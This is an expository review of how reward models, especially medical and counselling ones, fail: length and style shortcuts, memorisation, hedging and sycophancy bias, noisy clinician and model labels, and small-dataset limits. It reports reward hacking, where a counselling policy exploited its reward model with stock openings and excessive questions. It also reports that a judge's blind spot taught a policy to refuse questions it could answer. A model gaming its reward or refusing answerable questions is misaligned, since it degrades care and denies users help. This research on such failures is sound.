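Real chat data contains some pairs in which the plainer answer wins. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 of them from a public collection of chat comparisons. In each pair, the human judge chose the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model trained on these exceptions could learn to put less weight on length, or it could memorise them and still favour long answers everywhere else.

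In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found signs that reward models memorise their training pairs. They trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and COMMUNITY (about 137,000). Each pair was in 20 of its dataset's subsets and absent from the other five. If the models gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.9 after training on a pair and 0.3 without it, the difference of 0.6 would measure how far they had memorised that pair.

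The reward models tended to judge a pair correctly without having trained on it when people had preferred the longer or more complex answer, but more often needed to have trained on that pair when people had preferred the simpler one. In PRISM, the heavily memorised pairs typically had brief chosen answers, some only a word long. The models also generalised easily to answers that complied with the request, but had to memorise cases where declining was better. An urgent referral is often short and often declines to give what the patient asked for, so the models could underrate it for both reasons, although neither dataset tests this.

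PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and which model wrote an answer was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. A reward model can evidently learn an author's style, so it is more plausible that Zhang, Eack and Chen's counselling reward models did too.

Verhoeven and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causal effects. The estimates are noisy because there are only five models per held-out pair. Their backbone had one billion parameters, but a smaller-scale rerun with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

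### Changing one feature at a time

Correlations in chat data can't show whether a reward model responds to length or to something that tends to accompany it. A controlled test changes one feature and leaves the content alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness this way. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove the exaggeration. GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in each pair, so the effects of rewriting couldn't easily explain a difference in score. Three people judged each pair.

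The four tested reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. All four had trained on the second version of the Skywork preference data, as had the Skywork model that did little better than guessing on counselling replies. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one answer used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, yet the trained models favoured jargon far more than people did. This is a problem for a medical reward model, since a patient may need the plain version and a wrong answer can be full of technical terms.

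Further training on pairs whose rejected answers contained the exaggerated feature cut the models' disagreement with people by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, while average RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and flattery, which the models had not favored more than people did before this training.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how hedging affects reward models' judgments. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and left the wrong ones unhedged. The accuracy of five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. This bias is worrying in a model that judges medical answers, because careful clinicians hedge often and with good reason.

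The models usually had the relevant knowledge. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The models then preferred the direct answer when they had ranked a question's options correctly and the hedged answer when they hadn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

An older reward model in the same study favoured wordy answers to school mathematics problems, as expected. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, more often picked a wrong answer over a right one when the right one was long. Removing a bias towards long answers can therefore create a bias against them, which is a problem for medical answers that need to be long, such as instructions for a patient going home with a new insulin pen.

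### Style for and against the right answer

RM-Bench, a public benchmark, comes closest to the polished-and-plain example. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark presents a right and a wrong answer to the same question in three styles each: short, long, and long with formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine combinations. In the easy combinations the right answer has the richer style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has the richer style.

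In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench. They also tried a remedy that gave less weight in the loss to pairs in which the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one depended heavily on formatting, padding and stock phrases. To measure this dependence, they stripped those features from each chosen answer during training and checked how much its lead changed.

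| Reward model | Richer style on the right answer | Matched style | Richer style on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, with the remedy | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the remedy | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

With ordinary training, the smaller model's score fell 50 points between the first column and the last, although the questions and the substance of the answers stayed the same. On the hard pairs it did worse than chance. The remedy recovered nearly nine points and barely lowered its score on the easy pairs, but even the best model in the table picked the wrong answer in 46% of the hard pairs.

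RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in medicine.

### Shortcuts in clinicians' preferences

Reward models can still learn shortcuts when the preferences come from clinicians instead of chat users. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a reward model that Sword Health, a digital health company, had built from clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. They trained a policy against it for 200 steps and tracked the results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations.

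The reward model's scores kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The policy had mostly learned mannerisms. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", though almost none had at the start. MindEval's measure of communication quality fell the most, from 3.29 to an average of 2.52 late in training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

One of these was asking several questions at once. Good counsellors ask questions, and psychologists presumably preferred replies that did, but the reward model rewarded questions so reliably that the policy asked them in conversations where they didn't belong. So a policy can exploit even a standard taken from the field. Baldo and colleagues had another language model monitor the training and write penalties for habits like this, and the average late in training rose from 3.39 to 3.84. Retraining the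 reward model on the faults they had found didn't stop the policy from exploiting it.

### When the backbone can't see the error

A reward model that used no shortcuts would still fail if it couldn't tell a right dose from a wrong one. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges do better on questions they can answer themselves. Eleven language models answered questions and then judged whether weaker models' answers were correct. The paper reports F1, a score that falls when a judge accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the judges scored 86 to 91 on questions they had answered correctly and 33 to 55 on the rest.

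Much of this gap comes from the mix of answers being judged rather than from the judges' lack of knowledge. If a strong judge gets a question wrong, the weaker models probably did too, so few of the answers it has to judge are correct. That lowers F1 for any judge that leans towards acceptance, as all 11 did. The individual scores fit this explanation. On the questions they had missed, the smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, scored highest at 54.9 and Llama 3.1 405B scored lowest at 32.7, which would be strange if only knowledge mattered. Lin and colleagues also conclude that the correctness of the judged answer mattered more than the judge's own ability. Still, the lean towards acceptance is a problem in itself, because a judge that can't work out the answer will tend to approve a wrong one.

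The medical evidence is thinner. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the faulty steps in a chain of medical reasoning. Within faulty chains, a reward model built for this purpose, Med-PRM-Reward, caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 39.9% of the correct ones. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also flagged too many steps, while two medical language models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3-8B, had a strong bias toward approving them. Some of these errors could come from badly set thresholds rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Still, the results for the two medical models show that medical training doesn't automatically produce a good medical judge.

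A small gap in a judge's knowledge can train a policy to refuse a whole category of questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied a judge that wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy trained on its verdicts then refused 98% of new questions of that kind. It still knew most of the capitals, since it answered 94% of them correctly once the researchers blocked "I don't know" as a reply. Changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. In medicine, a reward model that marks down a dozen correct answers about a recently approved class of drugs could teach a policy to avoid the whole subject.

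### When the field wants a different answer

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish baby. One reply gives a clear, accurate dosing table, and the other asks for the baby's age and weight. A chat user would probably prefer the table because it answers the question, but a paediatrician would prefer the reply that asks for more information, because a fever in a two-month-old needs urgent assessment, which matters more than the dose. Both replies are polished and free of errors, so a reward model with plenty of medical knowledge and no reliance on shortcuts could still score the table higher, as the chat user would.

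The usual way of collecting preferences makes this worse, because annotators judge each reply without seeing the conversation that follows. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes simulating the next turns before labeling, which can reverse the preference between the same two replies. A simulated user answers the clarifying question, the assistant then replies, and the label favors whichever route led to the answer the user wanted. If both did, the direct answer wins, to discourage needless questions.

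Reward models adjust poorly even when the user spells out what kind of answer is wanted. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 1,097 items. Each item has four answers to one request, which differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a version of the request that makes that answer the right choice. In one item, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a longer, casual one.

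Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and prompted judges. When choosing between two answers, the best performer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the intended one 69.97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing among all four answers, the best performer was Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model working as a judge, which scored 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewording the request without changing its meaning also changed the results. The Skywork model ranked all four answers in the same order across three wordings in only 58% of cases.

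The best scalar model scored only 65.85% on the mathematics and coding items. The researchers checked that the answers to these items were correct, so a failure to spot errors can't explain the low scores. These models seem to have fixed preferences for certain kinds of answers, which the prompt only partly overrides.

Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, so the right choice may be less obvious in some items than intended. None of the four domains is medical, but a medical consultation is likely to be harder in one respect, because patients rarely state the standard their doctor should apply.

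### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test for shortcuts is to match the style of the two answers. If a reward model fails on a set of clinical pairs but recovers once someone rewrites both answers to the same length, format and level of confidence, shortcuts caused the failure. On RM-Bench, the smaller Qwen model gained 33 points this way. Matching length alone isn't enough, because answers of equal length, like those in UltraMedical's Length subset, can still differ in style.

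A larger backbone trained on the same preferences should help if knowledge is missing, but it may also reduce reliance on shortcuts, so a gain alone doesn't show that knowledge was the problem. When Liu and colleagues went from four to eight billion parameters, scores rose by 2.2 points on matched pairs and 8.5 points on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer. The larger model could also read longer texts during training, so size wasn't the only change. On RMGAP, Qwen3-235B beat the best seven-billion-parameter judge by only three points on pairs.

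A cleaner test keeps the backbone and drops the questions it can't answer. Fein and colleagues used this approach to test whether reward models favor agreement with the user. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct option its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The five models favored the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the models had ranked the correct option first before the suggestion was added.

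One can test whether a reward model is applying the wrong standards by writing the field's criteria into the prompt, for example that a reply should establish the child's age before giving a dose. A jump in accuracy would mean that the model could apply these criteria but did not do so by default. If accuracy did not jump, the result would be harder to interpret, because RMGAP shows that reward models often fail to act on preferences they have been given.

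None of these studies ran all three tests on the same set of specialist pairs, so nobody yet knows how much each cause contributes to the loss in medicine or counselling.

### General reward models that do well

Some general reward models judge specialist pairs well. Nemotron did so on the PsyCoPref counselling pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 led the scalar models on *PRMB*. These results might suggest that chat preferences aren't the problem.

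The objection is partly right. Two Llama reward models of the same size scored 24 points apart on PsyCoPref. Knowledge in the backbone is unlikely to explain the gap, so it probably came from the general preference data used to train them. A developer who picks the right general data may need fewer specialist preference pairs.

But a high score doesn't show that a reward model is free of shortcuts. A model that gives polish a weight of 1.0 and correctness a weight of 0.4 will still rank a pair correctly whenever the better specialist answer is also the more polished one. The top model on *PRMB* was one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested for a tendency to agree with the user. On questions it could otherwise get right, it favored the user's wrong suggestion 58% of the time. Patients often make such suggestions ("it's just a migraine, isn't it?"), and a test set without them wouldn't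 reveal the fault.

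## Where specialist preference labels come from and how reliable they are

Preference pairs from the field itself could correct many of these faults, but only if their labels are right. Developers can ask clinicians to pick the better of two answers, have a language model pick instead, or count a doctor's real reply as the chosen answer and some other reply as the rejected one. Clinicians' comparisons are slow, expensive and less reliable than they might seem. In OpenAI's HealthBench data, physicians disagreed about more than a fifth of the cases they graded. The other two methods are cheap, but a reward model can score very well on their labels by learning the habits of the people or models that produced them.

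### Six datasets behind one medical reward model

Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) learned from all three kinds of label. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) lists the pairs used to train its reward model.

| Task | Pairs | Answers compared | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reply in a consultation | 470 | AMIE against Gemini 1.5 Pro | Clinical experts |
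| Managing a cardiology case | 1,473 | AMIE against a human expert | Expert's answer better by default |
| Managing a breast cancer case | 100 | AMIE against a human expert | Expert's answer better by default |
| Next reply in a consultation | 2,184 | AMIE or Gemini 1.5 Pro against Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Explaining an exam answer | 191 | Two answers from Med-PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
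| Summarising a health record | 65 | Two answers from Med-PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

Palepu and colleagues count the first three sets, 2,043 of the 4,483 pairs, as human preferences. But in 1,573 of those, the expert's answer counts as better by default. Probably only the 470 consultation pairs, about a tenth of the total, record a clinician's choice between two answers.

For each of these 470 pairs, the clinician read a short description of the patient, the conversation so far and two possible replies. The conversations all covered conditions from a list of 464 common ones. Gemini's 2,184 consultation pairs also covered 628 uncommon conditions, so the consultation labels for those came only from a language model, whose knowledge of them is likely to be weakest.

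### When a language model does the labelling

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave each reply a score from 1 to 7, and in some pairs it was scoring its own reply. In the same project, while designing the part of AMIE that writes treatment plans, Palepu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare AMIE's plans with plans written by people. Gemini chose the machine-written plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, which the researchers link to a known bias of model judges towards machine-written text. The reward model's training data therefore combined a rule that the expert is always better with labels from a judge that usually favoured the machine. The two sets of cases differ, but the rule and the labels are unlikely to both be good guides to how experts and machines compare.

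Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models grade medical answers in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Five language models answered questions from a flashcard collection that German medical students use. Ten physicians and nine language models then marked the answers correct or incorrect. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of physicians averaged 0.612. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians reached 0.709 against the consensus of their colleagues.

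A good model can thus mark short factual answers about as well as a physician. Choosing between two long replies to a patient is harder, and the physicians here also had a reference answer. Even on this easier task, four of the five models that had written answers rated those answers more favourably than models from other families did.

The models also rarely abstained when they couldn't judge an answer. Physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, but seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of evaluations. UltraMedical's reviewers could skip a pair, but a model will usually label it anyway, and the finished dataset doesn't show which labels are well founded.

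### Taking the doctor's reply as the better one

Consultation websites and hospital records contain many questions that doctors have already answered, and those answers can serve as the preferred replies in preference pairs. *ChiMed-GPT*, which introduces a Chinese medical language model with 13 billion parameters, and *PrivMedChat* both build their pairs this way.

In *CHIMED-GPT*, Tian, Gan and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs from 4,000 questions, using a doctor's reply as the chosen answer and a reply from BenTsao, an earlier Chinese medical model, as the rejected one. They trained on 3,800 pairs and held out 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Their first reward model reached 98% accuracy on the validation pairs after about 200 training steps. If it used the batch size reported for the final version, eight pairs per step, it had seen about 1,600 pairs by then, less than half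 the training set.

Two of their examples suggest why the reward model learned so fast. Asked how to avoid swollen gums, BenTsao replied with one sentence recommending good personal hygiene. A doctor answering a similar question named a likely cause, warned that untreated gum disease can lead to tooth loss, suggested a hospital check-up if the pain was bad, and wished the patient good health. A reward model could tell such replies apart by their length or by the closing good wishes.

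In both the training and held-out pairs, every chosen reply came from a doctor and every rejected one from BenTsao, so the model could get every pair right by recognising the author. Medical judgement couldn't improve on that and is harder to learn. This is a more likely explanation of the problem than overfitting, the one Tian and colleagues give, because an overfitted model normally does badly on held-out pairs and this one did very well on them.

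The clue to which reply a doctor wrote is useless after training, because the developers used their reward model to rank only replies that ChiMed-GPT had written. A reward model that had learned to recognise doctors' replies would give the highest score to the reply that sounded most like a doctor's, whether or not its advice was right.

To make the pairs harder, Tian and colleagues added replies from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo to each question. They assumed the doctor's reply was best, followed by GPT-4's, GPT-3.5's and BenTsao's, and paired each reply with the next one down. This gave three pairs per question, or 11,400 for training. Accuracy was lower on the new pairs, which they took as a sign that the reward model was learning finer distinctions.

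This is an improvement because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are harder to tell apart than a doctor and BenTsao. But the ranking was based on assumptions about the authors rather than a judgement of each reply, so some of the lost accuracy may come from wrong labels. A reward model could also learn to recognise four authors instead of two.

An example in the same paper shows how doubtful the ranking can be. A woman who is 37 weeks pregnant has had diarrhoea five times in a day. GPT-4 warns that dehydration could bring on early labour and tells her to contact a doctor or go to hospital at once. ChiMed-GPT also mentions early labour, then names two medicines to take under a doctor's guidance and recommends fluids and a light diet. Tian and colleagues present GPT-4's reply as unsatisfactory, but an obstetrician might disagree.

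Researchers have also hidden an answer's author in other ways. Palepu and colleagues had AMIE's cardiology answers rewritten in the experts' style, because the experts' answers were shorter and more specific. In *IvyGPT*, a paper on another Chinese medical model, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) took all the replies from one model. Scorers rated these replies partly on how well they matched a real doctor's diagnosis, so the doctor's words served as an answer key instead of a competing reply. The paper mentions both human scorers and a scoring language model, so the source of the labels is unclear. Length could still have influenced the scores, since IvyGPT's replies grew longer after reinforcement learning and Wang and colleagues describe the longer replies as richer.

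An easy check is to give the reward model the two replies without the patient's question. If it still picks the doctor's reply nearly every time, its accuracy is weak evidence that it can tell which reply suits the patient.

### HealthBench and the agreement between physicians

The best public evidence on how far physicians agree about AI answers comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations between an AI model and a patient or clinician. Language models generated some of them, and others came from people trying to expose the models' weaknesses. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build the test, which has 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. One criterion might be that a reply about a feverish baby asks the baby's age. Each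 criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks whether a reply meets each criterion. To test how reliable these checks are, OpenAI had physicians judge replies against 34 standard criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply checked against one criterion. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians.

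GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good a substitute for a physician as another physician would be, but this is not a high standard. The 55–75% range probably refers to macro F1, which averages a score for "met" and a score for "not met" so that the commoner verdict doesn't dominate. Plain agreement was higher, with physicians unanimous in 77.5% of cases. Much of that would happen by chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree in

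$$0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$$

or 65% of cases. The actual figure is only a little over a third of the way from there to perfect agreement.

Physicians may also agree more about some models' answers than about others'. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared how two groups of physicians graded answers from 11 language models. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772 but ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the answers. It fell below 0.6 in more than 28% of cases for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, compared with 5% to 7% for the three models with the highest agreement. Labels in a dataset that mixes answers from several models can therefore be much noisier for some models than for others.

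HealthBench also casts doubt on the rule that a doctor's reply is the better one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, replies that doctors wrote without AI help scored lowest in a comparison with models from September 2024. Doctors could improve those models' replies by editing them, but by April 2025 unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians. A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, gave similar results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for a version set up for clinicians.

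OpenAI, which built both tests, acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the criteria may reward thoroughness that a busy doctor would leave out. But in Palepu and colleagues' trial with patient actors, specialist physicians also rated AMIE's management of patients as no worse overall than that of 21 primary care doctors. Labels that always favour the doctor may have been nearly right when the other reply came from BenTsao, but many would be wrong if it came from a current model.

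### Why physicians disagree

Correcting for how strict each physician is would remove little of the disagreement between them. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the physicians' verdicts into parts and found that the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Dropping the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

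The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, since some replies meet a criterion and others don't. A rough calculation can separate the two. Two physicians judging the same case disagree about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no verdicts the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11. The case-specific part of the variance is 0.148. After allowing for the small effect of the physician's identity, disagreement makes up roughly 70% of that part, and the rest is real differences between replies. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, so better wording of the criteria would probably not help much.

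Missing information made a clearer difference to how often physicians disagreed. Other physicians had already tagged some of the conversations by whether they involved uncertainty and why. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out details or written something ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Where medicine had no settled answer, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

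If a parent asks about a feverish baby without giving an age, one physician may imagine a six-week-old and another a toddler, and they will judge the same reply differently. Adding the age would resolve that disagreement. But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would remain even if case descriptions were complete.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so the extent of this inconsistency is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal but noncancerous cells and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

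Disagreement was highest in conversations that tested whether a model asks for missing context (30.0%), followed by those about emergency referrals (25.8%). The labels are therefore least reliable in two of the areas where chat preferences are most likely to mislead a reward model, and so where developers most need specialist labels.

### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer in a share a of pairs, and a share e of the labels are wrong. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent. The reward model matches the label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because a pair has only two answers to choose from. Its measured accuracy is therefore

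$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A reward model that is right 90% of the time, tested on labels of which 15% are wrong, scores

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.78$$

or 78%. A perfect reward model would score 85%. A tester who knows the error rate can work backwards to the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

Wrong labels also make reward models harder to tell apart. If 15% of labels are wrong, a real lead of four points appears as 2.8, and a tester needs about twice as many pairs to detect it. If 40% are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 60% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 58%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly concludes that when labels are only 60% certain, a test may fail to separate experts from non-experts, and a score above 80% on 100 cases is almost impossible.

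Extra clinicians can help. If three clinicians each mislabel 15% of pairs independently, their majority vote is wrong in

$$3 \times 0.15^2 \times 0.85 + 0.15^3 \approx 0.061$$

or 6.1% of pairs, and the reward model that scored 78% would now score 85%. But voting does nothing about errors that the clinicians share, such as a wrong guess that they all make about a missing detail. HealthBench's data offers little scope for voting anyway, since 94% of its cases have only two graders.

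Random errors do less harm in training than in testing. If 15% of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives the better answer a probability of 0.85, which means scoring it 1.73 higher than the other answer. The reward model becomes less confident but still ranks the answers correctly, provided it has enough pairs and doesn't memorise the wrong labels. Consistent errors can reverse the ranking, and a test with labels from the same source then counts the reversed ranking as correct.

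### Scores that are too high

Developers often treat the agreement between experts as the highest score a model could honestly reach. This is a mistake. If two doctors are each right about 85% of pairs and their errors are independent, they agree with each other in

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

or 74.5% of pairs. A perfect reward model would agree with either doctor 85% of the time, more than ten points above their agreement with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to show that a model can beat the agreement between annotators, as the title of *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* states.

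The real limit is the accuracy of the labels, which nobody can observe directly. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) draws this distinction between how often annotators are right and how often they agree. With two equally good annotators and independent errors, the agreement rate A gives an estimate of each one's accuracy q:

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

In this example, a reward model could score 80%, which is higher than the doctors' agreement, even if its errors were independent of the labeller's. At a score of 95%, the formula for true accuracy would give 114%, which is impossible, so the errors can't be independent and the model must be repeating some of the labeller's mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right and warns that a score much above that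 would mean agreeing with labeller error.

Applying the same arithmetic to the therapists' check of PsyCoPref gives an accuracy of about 95% for GPT-4o's labels, below the 98% that the domain reward models scored. This is only suggestive, because the therapists checked just 200 pairs and may have shared some errors with GPT-4o. ChiMed-GPT's first reward model also scored 98%, which could reflect answer quality only if the doctor's reply was better for nearly every question. That is conceivable when the competing replies came from BenTsao, but the speed at which the model learned suggests that it relied on a shortcut.

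A developer can check whether a reward model has learned the first labeller's habits by asking several clinicians who had no part in the original labelling to relabel a few hundred test pairs, with the patient's details filled in. The model has learned those habits if its accuracy is lower on the new labels than on the original ones by more than errors in the new labels can explain.

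## What a few thousand examples can teach a reward model

A hospital that labels its own preference pairs may end up with a few thousand, compared with the 1.8 million used for UltraMedical's reward model. A few thousand good pairs can teach a reward model to apply a standard if its backbone already has the necessary knowledge. They can't teach it to judge kinds of cases missing from the data, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't help. In the most direct medical test, a method called GFRIEND reached 83% accuracy after training on 3,000 pairs, while GPT-4o scored 81% without that training.

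### How the error shrinks as the dataset grows

An eight-billion-parameter reward model can fit 3,000 labels in many ways that would make it judge new answers badly. Developers often limit this overfitting by training only briefly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) makes only one pass through each of its four datasets, which contain between 3,217 and 263,256 pairs, because they are small relative to the model's capacity.

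Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive an upper limit on the error of a simplified reward model. They assume that the backbone stays fixed and turns each question and answer into a list of d numbers, called features. The reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so training only has to find d weights. If people choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and the pairs vary in every feature, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

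$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

- θ* is the list of true weights, and θ̂ is the list that training finds.
- n is the number of preference pairs, and d is the number of weights.
- δ is the chance that the limit fails. It matters little, because cutting it from 5% to 1% adds only 1.6 to a sum that includes d.
- C is a constant whose value isn't given.
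- γ equals 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L caps the size of the feature list, B caps the size of the weight list, and LB is therefore the largest possible score. It shrinks as scores grow. When one answer is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, so the choice reveals little about how much better it is.
- Σ records how the two answers in each training pair differ in their features. Measured with Σ, the left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted score difference over the training pairs.

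Because n is under a square root, halving this limit takes about four times as many pairs. A hospital with 3,000 pairs would need 12,000. If a clinician takes five minutes to label a pair, the extra 9,000 would take 750 hours, and halving the limit again would require another 36,000 pairs. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no training method can make the quality of the answers chosen with the learned rewards improve faster than this.

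The limit shows why small datasets are a problem, although it can't be used to predict how many pairs a real reward model needs, partly because C is unknown and partly because developers usually train the backbone too. Llama-3-8B passes 4,096 features to its last layer. With 3,000 pairs, at least 1,096 independent combinations of those features have the same value for both answers in every pair, so the labels can't determine their weights. Reward models still learn something from so few pairs, probably because pretraining has arranged the features so that real answers differ along far fewer than 4,096 combinations. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about the features of meaningful questions and answers.

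### Cases that never appear

Training pairs teach a reward model only about the kinds of difference they contain. Suppose a clinic's 3,000 pairs all come from dermatology, and the two answers in a pair never differ in whether they send the patient to an emergency department. The loss is the same whatever weight the reward model gives to emergency referral. Another 9,000 such pairs would leave that weight just as uncertain, but a few dozen pairs about chest pain would start to reduce the uncertainty.

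Rare cases cause trouble even in a mixed dataset. If a share f of questions concern some condition, the chance that none of n randomly drawn pairs includes it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

In a dataset of 3,000 pairs, a condition that comes up once in 1,000 questions appears three times on average, so one wrong label would seriously distort what the reward model learns about it. There is a 5% chance that the condition doesn't appear at all. For a condition that comes up once in 10,000 questions, that chance is 74%.

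Gaps like these become dangerous when the reward model is used to choose the answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which the one the reward model scores highest is worse than the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many pairs the model is trained on. This is over-optimisation again, caused here by answers that the training pairs hardly cover.

Their remedy is to give each answer the lowest score consistent with the data. Answers unlike those in the training pairs are marked down the most. With this scoring, the shortfall in the same four-answer problem shrinks as pairs are added. The exact calculation may not be feasible for a large neural network. Developers approximate it by penalising a policy for drifting from the model it started as. This keeps the policy closer to answers that the reward model has some basis for judging.

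Adding more pairs without regard to their content also gives disappointing results on general data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a separate reward model on almost every popular open preference dataset, and another on all of them combined. None beat the model it trained on its own curated mixture.

### How GFRIEND trains on 3,000 medical pairs

A preference label shows which of two answers was chosen, but not why. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) try to get more out of each label by having a language model argue for its choice many times. They took 3,500 entries from iCliniq, a website where patients ask doctors questions, and used 3,000 for training and 500 for validation. Each entry has a question, an accepted answer and a rejected one. Most entries come from a single specialty or disease area.

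The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning. They then gave it each question with both answers and had it write several judgements, varying the prompt and the randomness each time. They didn't show it which answer the label favoured, so only some of the judgements agreed with the label.

They next measured how confident the model was in each judgement, using perplexity. For a text of T tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

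$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

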